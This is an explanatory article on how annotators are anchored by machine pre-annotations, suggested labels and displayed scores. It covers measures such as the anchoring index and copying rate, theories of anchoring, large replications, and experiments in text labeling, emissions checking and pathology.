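# Anchoring of annotators on pre-annotations, suggested labels and displayed model scores

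## What annotators are shown before they label, and how its pull is measured

Annotators attach labels to data, such as a topic to a passage of text, a grammatical category to a word, or a verdict to a pair of chatbot answers. Their software often first shows them a label that a machine has proposed, a score, or another person's opinion, which they then accept or change. The resulting labels can differ a good deal from those that similar people give unaided. Whether the difference does harm depends largely on how often the displayed information is right.

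In a recorded community conversation in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic, a speaker praises a place called Phipps, which has activities for children and where people can get jobs. An annotator working without suggestions reads the passage next to a list of 20 labels and ticks any that apply. They might choose "Civic Organizations" or the label for resources that helped people through the pandemic, since its definition mentions employment. They might also choose no label, because the speaker never mentions a decision about health. Another annotator sees the same passage and list, plus a line under the passage suggesting the label "Employers". The codebook (the written definitions of the labels) reserves that label for workplaces that played a part in someone's health decisions, which the speaker does not clearly describe. But because the speaker did mention jobs, the annotator now needs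 a reason to reject the suggestion.

The passage comes from an experiment by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They had five people label each of 200 passages without help, and had other groups of five label the same passages with suggestions from the large language model GPT-4. Of the labels GPT-4 proposed, a majority of the five chose 40% when working without help and 81 to 87% in the groups that saw the suggestions, depending on how the interface presented them.

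### What the labels are for, and what a display can contain

Developers use these labels as a gold standard, the set of labels they treat as correct when they train or test a model. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) notes that research on language processing commonly uses gold standards for both purposes. If annotators let an error through, a model can therefore learn it in training and then be marked correct for repeating it in the test.

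Companies that make chatbots also collect preference labels, which record which of two model outputs a rater judged better. They use these labels to train a reward model, a separate model that scores outputs, and then use its scores to train the chatbot further. Preferences usually have no reference answer to check against, so a rater's mistake is hard to find later.

A suggestion here means any label, score or verdict that an annotator sees before settling on a label. It is usually a draft label. In pre-annotation, a machine drafts labels for a whole dataset and annotators review them instead of starting from scratch. Berzak and colleagues give the example of annotating the grammar of "you need help". An annotator starting from scratch fills in three empty columns for each word: its part of speech, the word it depends on, and the relation between the two. An annotator reviewing a draft reads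 columns that are already filled in and changes the wrong entries. Here the draft has "help" as a verb, and the reviewer corrects it to a noun.

Some displays add a number, either a score for the item, such as a toxicity of 0.87, or the model's confidence in its draft. Others add an explanation, such as highlighted words or a sentence of reasons. Some show judgments from earlier raters, as a review site does when it displays the average rating above the box where a user enters a new one.

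The layout can make a suggestion easier or harder to accept. In some versions of their interface, Schroeder and colleagues printed the suggested tags as text, so annotators still had to tick the boxes themselves. In another version, they highlighted the suggested options in advance. Berzak and colleagues put a # sign next to every drafted word, and reviewers had to delete the sign to approve the draft. The extra keystroke was meant to stop reviewers from approving entries they had not looked at.

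### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is a shift in judgment toward a value seen beforehand, beyond what the information in that value justifies. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had considered 10%, and 45% among those who had considered 65%.

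The cleanest test of anchoring uses a number that is irrelevant to the answer, for two reasons that Chapman and Johnson (2000) give in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*. First, nobody can defend the influence of a wheel of fortune as a sensible use of evidence. Second, when the number is obviously arbitrary, participants are less likely to assume that the experimenter mentioned it for a reason and follow it out of politeness. In one experiment they describe, the experimenters derived an anchor from participants' own telephone numbers and then asked them for the year of Attila the Hun's defeat.

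Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough, whatever the psychological cause. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a tendency to over-rely on automated decisions, and contrasts it with algorithmic aversion, in which people distrust an answer because a machine gave it. Automation bias overlaps with anchoring, but anchoring can come from any value, including a random one or one that a person supplied, and it can affect someone who is thinking hard. Automation bias requires a machine, and it includes the annotator who clicks "correct" without reading, who leaves the same label in the data file as the anchored annotator.

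Experiments on labelling often cannot distinguish the two from each other, or either one from sensible reliance on the draft label. The main obstacle is that a draft label, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, carries information. A decent model is right more often than chance, so an unsure annotator has some reason to accept its label. Showing random labels would remove this reason, but annotators would probably learn to ignore them, and we would learn little about the effect of drafts that are mostly right.

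Researchers can vary what annotators know about the source of a suggestion. Berzak and colleagues did not tell their reviewers whether a draft came from software or from a person, so any pull they found is less likely to come from reviewers knowingly deferring to a machine. Schroeder and colleagues showed the same GPT-4 suggestions with and without a notice that they came from AI. In every version of the display with GPT-4 suggestions, between 81 and 87% of the suggested labels were given by the majority of annotators, so the notice changed that share by at most six percentage points. This is evidence against the idea that annotators followed the suggestions mainly because they were told an AI had made them. It does not establish anchoring in the strict sense, because the annotators may have guessed the source or found the suggestions helpful.

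### Measures for numerical judgments

For judgments on a numerical scale the standard measure is the anchoring index, which compares people who saw a high anchor with people who saw a low one:

anchoring index = (median answer under the high anchor − median answer under the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. For the United Nations question, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

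The index comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), which set out a method for choosing comparable anchors across different questions. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) describes their design. A calibration group of 53 Berkeley students estimated 15 uncertain quantities without seeing an anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates became the low and high anchors. Another 103 students then judged whether each quantity was above or below an anchor and gave their own estimates. The mean index was 0.49, so the estimates moved about half as far as the anchors did.

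Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, applied the index to a mobile game whose players predict real events, such as how long a flight from Toronto to Paris will take. As a hint, some players saw the flight's longest duration over a ten-day period, and others saw its shortest. The mean index was 0.61. Yasseri and Reher think it was probably so high because the hints were true and often relevant. They also concede that informative hints provide weaker evidence of bias, because the players had some reason to use them. Draft labels have the same problem, usually more severely.

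A measure from research on advice, the weight of advice, follows a single person through a change of mind. The person answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a rater scores a comment 40 out of 100 for toxicity, learns that a model gave it 80, and revises the score to 52. The weight is 12/40, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means that the rater ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that the rater adopted it outright. (If the first answer already equals the advice, the weight has no value, since the formula then divides by zero.)

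A weight near 0.3 is typical. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way toward advisers whose description implied low quality, 37% toward neutral ones and 48% toward those who sounded expert. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats a warning from earlier work that a mean of 0.3 may result from a mixture of strategies. Ten raters could produce that mean if each moved 30% of the way, or if three adopted the advice whole and seven ignored it, and the two cases would affect a dataset very differently.

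By the usual standard, people in these studies give advice too little weight. When two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging their answers gives the best result on average. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* therefore puts the rational influence of advice at about 0.5 when adviser and judge are equally accurate, and higher or lower as the gap in their accuracy widens. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reports one explanation for the shortfall, which is that people anchor on their own first answer. Asking annotators to answer before they see the suggestion therefore does not free them from anchoring, though the anchor is then at least their own. A low weight of advice in that procedure is also weak evidence of how suggestions affect annotators who see them first and never form an answer of their own.

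### Measures for labels

Most annotation produces categories, and a median is of little use when the answer is "noun" or "verb". A simple model fills the gap. Let p be the rate at which annotators give the label in question when they see no suggestion, and let P_assisted be the rate when the display suggests it. Assume that in a share a of judgments the annotator takes over the suggestion, and in the rest judges as if there were none. Then P_assisted = a + (1 − a)p, and solving for a gives the copying rate:

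a = (P_assisted − p) / (1 − p)

The denominator is the share of cases in which annotators would not have given the label without the display. If the display raises the rate from 40% to 82%, a = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. A rise from 90% to 97% also gives 0.70, although the raw change is only seven points. The formula has the same form as a one-anchor version of the anchoring index in *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China*, which divides the distance between the anchored and control groups' medians by the distance between the anchor and the control group's median.

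The copying rate is calculated as if annotators either copied the suggestion or judged alone, but they also do things in between. An annotator who checks the suggestion against the codebook and changes their mind for a good reason counts as copying. The rate also depends on how many annotators have to agree. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, when at least three of the five annotators had to agree, the share of suggested labels that passed rose from 40% to between 81 and 87%, which gives a copying rate of 0.68 to 0.78. When at least four had to agree, the share rose from 24% to between 56 and 65%, for a copying rate of 0.42 to 0.54. When all five had to agree, it rose from 8% to between 28 and 38%, for a copying rate of 0.22 to 0.33.

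None of these is the copying rate of one person. Majority voting can turn a moderate shift in individual labels into a large shift in the final label. If each of five people independently gives a label with probability 0.45, a majority gives it about 41% of the time. If the individual probability rises to 0.69, a majority gives it 82% of the time. The individual copying rate is then 0.44, while the majority's is about 0.70. Actual passages vary in difficulty, so the example shows only the direction of the effect, but a published copying rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was calculated from individual labels or majority votes.

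Where a gold standard exists, two further rates can be calculated. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that annotators leave unchanged, and overcorrection is the share of correct suggestions that they wrongly change. Beck and colleagues used both in a task where people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen stated a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. Of the seven scored screens, four had a wrong figure and three had a correct one. Someone who accepted one wrong figure and rejected one correct figure would have an undercorrection rate of 25%, an overcorrection rate of 33% and an accuracy of five in seven. Someone who accepted every figure would have an undercorrection rate of 100% and an overcorrection rate of zero.

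Neither rate alone shows how the display affected annotators, because someone who leaves a wrong figure uncorrected might have made the same mistake without a suggestion. Every participant in Beck and colleagues' experiment saw a suggestion, so the results can show which conditions led people to catch more errors, but not how they would have done with only the table. Measuring that requires a control arm, a random subset of items that people label without any suggestion.

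### When following the suggestion is sensible

Suppose that a label has only two possible values, that an annotator working alone is right with probability h, that a model is right with probability m, and that their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. Given a disagreement, the probability that the model is the one who is right is

m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

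Suppose an annotator is right 80% of the time and a model 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the model is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, so an annotator who knows nothing else about the item should accept the model's label. If the model is right only 70% of the time, the probability is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 37%, and the annotator should keep their own label. The probability is 50% when the two are equally accurate.

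People and models tend to mislabel some of the same items, so independence is a strong assumption. Shared errors do not change the break-even point, though. If the 80% annotator and the 90% model were both wrong on 5% of items, instead of the 2% that independence implies, the model would be right in 75% of their disagreements. Shared errors produce no disagreement, so reviewing disagreements will not find them. With more than two possible labels, the annotator and the model can also be wrong in different ways, and the formula then overstates how often the model is right.

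The calculation also assumes that the annotator has formed an opinion that can differ from the suggestion, and that the average accuracies apply to the item being labeled. An annotator who is certain about a particular passage has good reason to overrule a model that is more accurate on average. Blind copying ignores that knowledge, so its effect on the data depends only on the model. The following figures come from the copying model above, for an annotator who is right 80% of the time when working alone and copies 70% of the time, whether or not the suggestion is right.

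| | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without suggestions | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy with suggestions | 87% | 73% |
| Undercorrection | 76% | 76% |
| Overcorrection | 6% | 6% |

The annotator behaves identically in both columns. Label accuracy rises by seven points with the better model and falls by seven with the worse one. In both cases, three quarters of the model's mistakes remain in the labels, whereas the same person working alone would get 20% of items wrong. A project manager who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice a problem in the first column.

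A shift toward the suggestion is therefore not necessarily an error, and a single copying rate for a whole dataset cannot show whether the shift helped. A more useful measure compares labels made with and without the display, separately for right and wrong suggestions. Annotators who accept 70% of the right suggestions and 10% of the wrong ones are checking them, but annotators who accept 70% of both are not, even if the average looks good. The comparison needs a gold standard made by people who did not see the suggestions, because labels corrected from the same drafts would count the surviving mistakes as correct. Even that may not be enough for the passage about Phipps, since careful readers of the codebook could reasonably disagree about which tag belongs there.

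## Why a value seen first moves a judgment, and how well the finding replicates

In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, people who had considered 65 gave a median estimate 20 percentage points higher than people who had considered 10. Tversky and Kahneman found that paying participants for accuracy did not reduce this effect.

Their 1974 article also describes anchoring on a number that people calculated themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Five seconds is enough for only the first few multiplications, so the students had to extrapolate from a partial result, which is larger when the big numbers come first. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one, while the correct answer is 40,320.

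Tversky and Kahneman explained both results by saying that people start from a value and adjust it, usually too little. This leaves open why people stop where they do. Psychologists have since proposed several answers, which differ on when an anchor should lose its influence and whether the process could work on labels as well as numbers.

### Adjustment that stops too early

*The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010) sets out the adjustment theory step by step. In this theory, someone who has considered whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 1,200 miles first picks a direction, then tries a value some distance from 1,200 and checks whether it seems reasonable. They report the value if it does, and otherwise move further and check again.

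Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich argue in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) that people adjust too little from a starting value because they stop at the near edge of the range they find plausible. For example, someone who would believe any length between 1,800 and 3,000 miles for a river will stop near 1,800 when working upward from 1,200, but near 3,000 when working downward from 5,000, even though they know the same things about the river in both cases.

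If the adjustment theory is right, people who try harder should end up further from the anchor. For decades, experimenters who offered money for accuracy found almost no such effect. Simmons and colleagues quote a 2002 review, which concluded that incentives reduce anchoring "very little if at all". Many researchers therefore abandoned the theory.

Epley and Gilovich revived part of the adjustment explanation by separating anchors people generate themselves from anchors an experimenter supplies. Many people asked when George Washington became president think of 1776, know the answer must be later, and adjust upward. People asked for the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C and adjust downward. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), participants who described their reasoning mentioned adjustment only when they had generated the anchor themselves.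 Epley and Gilovich later found that incentives moved people further from self-generated anchors but not from supplied ones. They concluded that supplied anchors must work through a different process.

Simmons and colleagues argued instead that self-generated anchors seemed special only because people usually know which side of them the answer lies on. They asked readers to imagine estimating the number of hairs on a buffalo after seeing the number 500,000. Someone with no idea might guess 520,000. Offered money for accuracy, that person has no reason to go higher, because the true number might well be below 500,000, and may even move back toward the anchor. If the anchor had been 10, they would know the answer was higher and could keep adjusting upward. In the experiments, motivating people to be accurate moved their estimates further from the anchor only when they were sure which direction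 to adjust, whether or not they had generated the anchor themselves.

The theory also implies that people with less time take fewer steps and stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in four preregistered studies in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below a number either half or twice the real length. Half of the participants had about two minutes for 30 rivers, and the others had no limit. Estimates after high hints exceeded those after low hints by 1,629 km in the hurried group and 1,507 km in the other, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. In the fourth study, 368 people answered questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's set, taking about four seconds per question under time pressure and ten without it. The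 anchors had a large effect in both groups, and again time pressure did not increase it.

Across all four studies (898 participants), the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. Röseler and colleagues concluded that people do not move steadily away from an anchor and stop when time or effort runs out, and suggested that they may move away and then partly back. The evidence is weaker for anchors people generate themselves, because the experimenters supplied every anchor. Hurried participants may also have adjusted faster instead of stopping earlier.

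### Stopping because thinking is costly, or because the step feels extreme

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) kept the idea of adjustment but treated early stopping as a sensible use of limited time. Suppose a first guess is 40 units from the truth and each further step of thought halves the remaining error, so that the first four steps remove 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 units. If a step is worth the effort only when it removes more than 4 units, a sensible person stops after three steps with an error of 5. If it must remove more than 8, they stop after two with an error of 10. The remaining error is always on the side of the anchor, even though the person stopped at the right point.

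This theory predicts that people anchor more when they lose more by taking time, and less when they lose more by making errors, whether the anchor is supplied or self-generated. Lieder and colleagues found that people relied more on anchors when they lost more by taking time. Röseler and colleagues object that the task differed so much from ordinary anchoring experiments that the result may not be anchoring. Their own results, from more conventional tasks, count against the prediction. However, they set a deadline rather than a penalty for each second, and they offered no reward for accuracy that participants could weigh against their time.

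*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) adds that people also stop adjusting early because large adjustments feel extreme. In one of its studies, participants adjusted less after considering whether the outcome would fall within a smaller distance of the anchor. A 500-mile adjustment presumably seems more drastic to someone who has just considered whether a value lies within 100 miles of the anchor than to someone who has considered 1,000 miles. Thinking takes both people the same effort, so a theory based on effort alone would not predict the difference.

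### Looking for evidence that fits

Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed the selective accessibility model, which explains anchoring without adjustment. In this model, a person who compares a quantity with an anchor tests whether the two might be equal. People tend to test an idea by looking for evidence in its favour, so the test brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. Someone asked whether the average new car costs more or less than a very high price might think of luxury cars. Those cars are still easy to recall when they estimate the average price, so their estimate is high.

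The anchor's effect should then depend on whether the recalled facts are useful for the next question. Facts that make a building seem tall, for example, are little help in estimating its width. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, found that the strength of anchoring depended on whether the recalled information applied to the estimate. When the information was unrepresentative and the two questions concerned sufficiently different things, estimates moved away from the anchor. A theory in which people simply adjust from the number predicts neither result.

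The model also implies that the comparison should have no effect on the estimate if making the estimate would have brought the same facts to mind anyway. In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, Bahník and Strack (2016) reported studies in which anchoring failed under such conditions.

More direct tests have not supported the selective accessibility model. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments using a test from an earlier experiment, which they regarded as a signature test of the mechanism, and a fifth using another method. They found no evidence for selective accessibility in any of them. In 2021 Bahník himself published *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*. Röseler and colleagues cite both papers as grounds for calling the model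 falsified. That may go too far, because a search for confirming evidence could affect an estimate without these tests detecting it. But the model has lost much of the support that made it the standard explanation for supplied anchors.

### A change in the scale

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued in *A Scale Distortion Theory of Anchoring* (2012) that an anchor may change how people use numbers without changing their idea of the object. Suppose someone thinks about a raccoon's weight, about 20 pounds, and then estimates a giraffe's. Next to 20 pounds, 1,000 pounds sounds enormous, so they give a lower number than they otherwise would, even though they imagine an animal of the same size.

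To test this, researchers can ask for the same judgment in a different form. If the anchor changed people's idea of the giraffe, it should also affect answers that don't use pounds, such as which vehicles weigh as much as a giraffe, but not if it changed only their use of the scale. Frederick and Mochon reported that seeing a number affected answers on that number's scale but generally not judgments on similar scales. Selective accessibility predicts that the effect would carry over, because facts that make a giraffe seem light should matter in whatever form people answer.

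None of these theories explains all the results, and more than one process could contribute to a single estimate. The anchoring effect itself is much better established than any of the theories.

### Large replications

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions as part of Many Labs, a project that tested 13 well-known psychological effects in 36 samples totalling 6,344 participants. Their one change was to tell participants whether a quantity was above or below the anchor instead of asking them, for example that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet or that it is lower than 45,500 feet.

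The table gives the means from the project's published data and Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' means divided by the spread of answers within the groups. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.8 large.

| Quantity | Low hint | High hint | Mean after low hint | Mean after high hint | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | more than 100 | fewer than 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 | 2.42 |
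| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | more than 2,000 | less than 45,500 | 11,800 | 34,500 | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | more than 200,000 | fewer than 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million | 1.79 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | more than 1,500 | less than 6,000 | 2,850 | 3,990 | 1.17 |

All four effects were statistically significant in all 36 samples. They were also larger than the d of 0.93 that Klein and colleagues calculated for the original study, but the figures are not directly comparable because the original d comes from an average correlation across 15 questions and a different design. The larger effects do not mean that the anchors moved people further in the replication. For Mount Everest, Jacowitz and Kahneman's students gave median estimates of 8,000 and 42,550 feet, which are further apart than the means in the replication.

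The anchoring index from the previous section, calculated with means instead of medians, is about 0.52 for Everest and 0.25 for the distance between the two cities. People may have relied less on the hint for the distance because they knew more about it, although four questions are too few to show this. The hints were true, as in Yasseri and Reher's game, so Many Labs is better evidence that anchoring is reliable than that it is irrational.

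The largest meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average was 0.825 on Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. Publication bias, the tendency for successful experiments to be published more often than failed ones, was extensive. The estimate remained large after corrections for this bias, and an earlier version of the paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, describes the reduction as small.

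Results vary widely around the average, and about 94% of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, the type used in the famous wheel-of-fortune experiment, or when it came from a different dimension, such as a length shown before a weight. It was also weaker when people encountered the number without having to compare anything with it.

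Studies of prices show a similar decline. In a 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number for products such as a bottle of wine. Students with higher digits then named higher maximum prices. Later researchers who rolled dice in front of participants and asked for selling prices instead of buying prices found no effect. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 studies of how much people would pay or accept for something and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies.

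### Numbers in the background

Later research casts doubt on Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich's 2008 claim that a number can influence an estimate even if it is irrelevant to the question and nobody draws attention to it. If the claim is true, an item number in the corner of an annotator's screen might affect a rating. A replication of one of their studies with a much larger sample found no effect. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) also concludes that the claim does not hold up, and notes that David Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020 from a meta-analysis and new experiments.

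The evidence for subliminal anchors, which appear too briefly for people to notice, is no better. One group of researchers reported an effect when participants took their time and concentrated, but another group reported in 2006 that the effect appeared only when participants were in a hurry. Röseler and colleagues later could not replicate the 2006 result.

### Expertise, incentives and warnings

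Experts also respond to anchors in their own field. *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment with trial judges who had more than 15 years of experience on average. Each read a case that included a demand for either 34 or 12 months in prison, and those who saw the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer. That difference is about 36% of the 22-month gap between the demands, the same proportion as in the United Nations question. The demand came from a computer science student with no legal expertise, so the judges had little reason to give it any weight. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack reported in 2006 that irrelevant numbers, including dice rolls, also influenced legal experts. Palo Alto University summarises a meta-analysis that found anchoring across legal experiments, though its strength seemed to depend on the situation.

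The 2002 review found that incentives did almost nothing to reduce anchoring, but the later *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds smaller anchoring effects in studies with incentives. Simmons and colleagues' explanation, that money should help only when people know which way to adjust, could account for both findings.

The evidence that warnings reduce anchoring is weaker. In a 2005 study of 48 people, Epley and Gilovich reported that telling participants about anchoring made them adjust further from anchors they had generated themselves. Other researchers repeated the study with groups of 207, 195 and 197 people and found no consistent effect. FORRT's catalogue entry for *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two replications of Epley and Gilovich's related 2006 experiments, one failed and one mixed. The researchers who ran the failed replication concluded that warnings do not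 change how far people adjust from self-generated anchors. These results may not apply to annotators, who can check a suggestion against the text, whereas most participants in these studies had only their memory.

Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that existing methods cannot reliably measure a person's susceptibility. An annotator who follows the anchor on one set of questions may not do so on the next, which makes it hard to identify the people most prone to anchoring and keep them away from suggestions.

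### From numbers to labels

A suggested label resembles the anchors that reliably shift judgments. It concerns the item being labeled, it comes from the same list or scale as the answer, and the annotator must accept or reject it. It is also usually plausible. In the adjustment theory, people first check whether the starting value seems reasonable, and a plausible suggestion passes that check immediately. An annotator who finds "Employers" good enough for the passage about Phipps may never consider the other 19 labels.

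However, the size of the effect in these experiments is a poor guide to how much harm suggestions do, because experimenters usually choose anchors far from the truth, while a model's draft labels are usually right.

The theories also differ in how well they apply to categories. Scale distortion cannot explain why an annotator switches from "noun" to "verb", because there is no halfway point between them. It could explain a shift in toxicity scores, and it implies that a displayed score of 0.87 might change the number an annotator types without changing whether they would remove the comment. Selective accessibility is easier to extend to categories, because an annotator who checks whether "Employers" fits will notice that the speaker mentions jobs. But given the failed replications, there is little reason to assume this happens with labels until it has been tested.

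In one of Röseler and colleagues' studies, sixty people saw a grid of the letters b and d for two seconds and chose which of two numbers was the correct count of b's. On some trials they first received a hint, such as "There are more than 15", whose number was closer to the wrong option. They chose the correct number about as often with a hint as without one. The study had fewer participants than planned, so it could have missed an effect. The hinted number was also never one of the two options, whereas a suggested label is one of the options an annotator chooses from. This difference may explain why Schroeder and colleagues found such large shifts with GPT-4's suggestions.

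The response format can reverse the effect. In another of the studies, 290 people estimated distances between cities by clicking on a line with the anchor marked on it. They moved too far from the mark, past the true distance, so raising the anchor by 100 km lowered their estimates by about 56 km. Hints had told them which side of the mark the answer was on. But an annotator who sees a model's toxicity score marked on a slider does not know whether it is too high or too low. Simmons and colleagues found that extra motivation did not move people further from the anchor when they lacked this information.

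## Which errors survive when annotators correct a machine's draft

To correct a draft label, an annotator has to notice that it may be wrong, decide that it is, and then change it. In an example from Berzak and colleagues, the draft labels "help" in "you need help" as a verb. An annotator who is skimming may never look at the word. Another may look at it and hesitate, since "help" is often a verb. An annotator who is sure that it is a noun still has to type a new part of speech and a new grammatical relation.

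An error survives if the annotator doesn't look properly at the label, doesn't recognise that it is wrong or doesn't change it, so even careful annotators can leave many errors. If annotators look properly at 90% of the wrong labels, recognise 80% of those as wrong and change 95% of the ones they recognise, they correct 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 68%, of the errors. The undercorrection rate is then 32%.

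### Slips and misapplied rules

How often annotators catch an error depends heavily on what they need to know to recognise it. In Beck and colleagues' task of checking emissions figures, 2,784 online participants each saw ten suggestions. The researchers wrote these themselves instead of using an AI, which let them choose the type of each error. They took the types from mistakes that language models had made in the same task.

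Participants caught 82% of the errors with a wrong digit and about 77% of those where the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors where the figure broke the definition rules, such as those on which emissions count, although every screen listed the rules at the bottom.

Participants overruled the supposed AI when a figure looked wrong to them. The suggestion for BlackBerry was correct, but seeing this required knowing two ways to calculate emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants handled that screen correctly. A poor grasp of the rules therefore led people not only to keep wrong figures but also to reject a correct one, which blind copying would not explain.

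Each of these rates comes from very few tables, because everyone saw the same ten. The experiment also had no control group, and people working without suggestions might break the definition rules just as often.

Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020), in *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, compared ten pathology experts' annotations with and without computer-generated marks. In one task, the experts marked dividing cells, which pathologists count when grading a tumour, in images of skin tumours from dogs. They first worked unaided. Two weeks later they corrected a prepared set of marks on the same images. The researchers had deleted 149 correct marks from this set and added 149 false ones. The experts knew the marks came from a computer, but not that some errors were deliberate.

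| Planted error | Share left uncorrected in the draft | Share of the same cells that experts got wrong unaided |
|---|---|---|
| False mark, easy to recognise | 71% | 14% |
| False mark, medium | 77% | 17% |
| False mark, hard to recognise | 84% | 26% |
| Missing mark, easy to spot | 59% | 34% |
| Missing mark, medium | 74% | 57% |
| Missing mark, hard to spot | 82% | 74% |

The experts missed many dividing cells even when they worked alone, so the draft explains only part of the missing marks. They seldom marked the draft's false positives when working alone, but they left most of those marks in place when correcting the draft. The copying rate defined earlier was 66 to 78% for the draft's false marks and 31 to 40% for its omissions. The experts kept 71% of even the easy false marks, which were on cells that a classifier had given a score of 0.2 or less for being a dividing cell.

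Overall, the experts' labels were much closer to the reference labels with the draft than without it. But the researchers had made the draft from the reference labels, so even someone who accepted it unread would have scored well.

The draft did less harm in the study's other tasks. In one, the experts sorted cells from horses' lungs into five types that look clearly different. They corrected 78% of the wrong types that the researchers had planted, and had classified 86% of the same cells correctly unaided. In another, they graded lung cells on a five-step scale by how much iron-containing pigment was visible, which varies continuously. They corrected 57% of the grades that the researchers had raised by one, and had graded 59% of those cells correctly unaided. Without the unaided figure, the 43% they didn't correct would look like strong anchoring.

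*Fooling the Crowd with Deep Learning-based Methods* (Marzahl, Aubreville and colleagues, 2019) reports a worse result from an earlier experiment on the same grading task. Twenty people, ranging from computer scientists with no knowledge of cells to veterinary pathologists, labelled the same images both unaided and by correcting a program's draft. The researchers had planted errors in some of the drafts, and participants left unchanged 67% of the grades the researchers had raised, about twice their average error rate when they worked alone. The software may have contributed, since it shaded each labelled cell, changing its appearance. Participants often switched the shading off to see the cell underneath.

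The same people restored 74% of the cells that the researchers had removed from the draft, whereas the ten experts in the 2020 study restored only 10% in a similar test. Each test removed cells from only five images, so neither figure is precise. *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) cites a similar problem in earlier work on text, where annotators marking names concentrated on those the draft had already marked and missed others. This cannot happen when every word needs a label, as in part-of-speech tagging, but an annotator can still fail to question a label the draft provides.

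A draft's influence on annotators also varies with how ambiguous the items are. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares the labels people gave to objects in images when they were and were not shown a proposed class. People clearly favoured the proposed class in Pascal VOC, a general collection of photographs, and among kitchen objects in COCO, another collection. The effect was weak or absent in KITTI, a collection of street scenes.

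### Effort, rewards and attitudes

Beck and colleagues also tested whether working conditions affect how many errors people catch. They randomly assigned participants to eight groups that differed in three ways. Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to click "incorrect". The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The results come from the seven screens after the first three.

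Participants who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions. They left more wrong figures uncorrected but also changed fewer correct ones. The paper reports inconsistent results for overall accuracy. Its text says accuracy was significantly higher with the requirement, at 68% against 66%, but its regressions, which adjust for age, attitudes and other characteristics, show no change. Over seven screens, two percentage points is about one extra correct answer for every seven people, so the difference is small even if it is real. Neither analysis suggests that the requirement made the labels less accurate overall.

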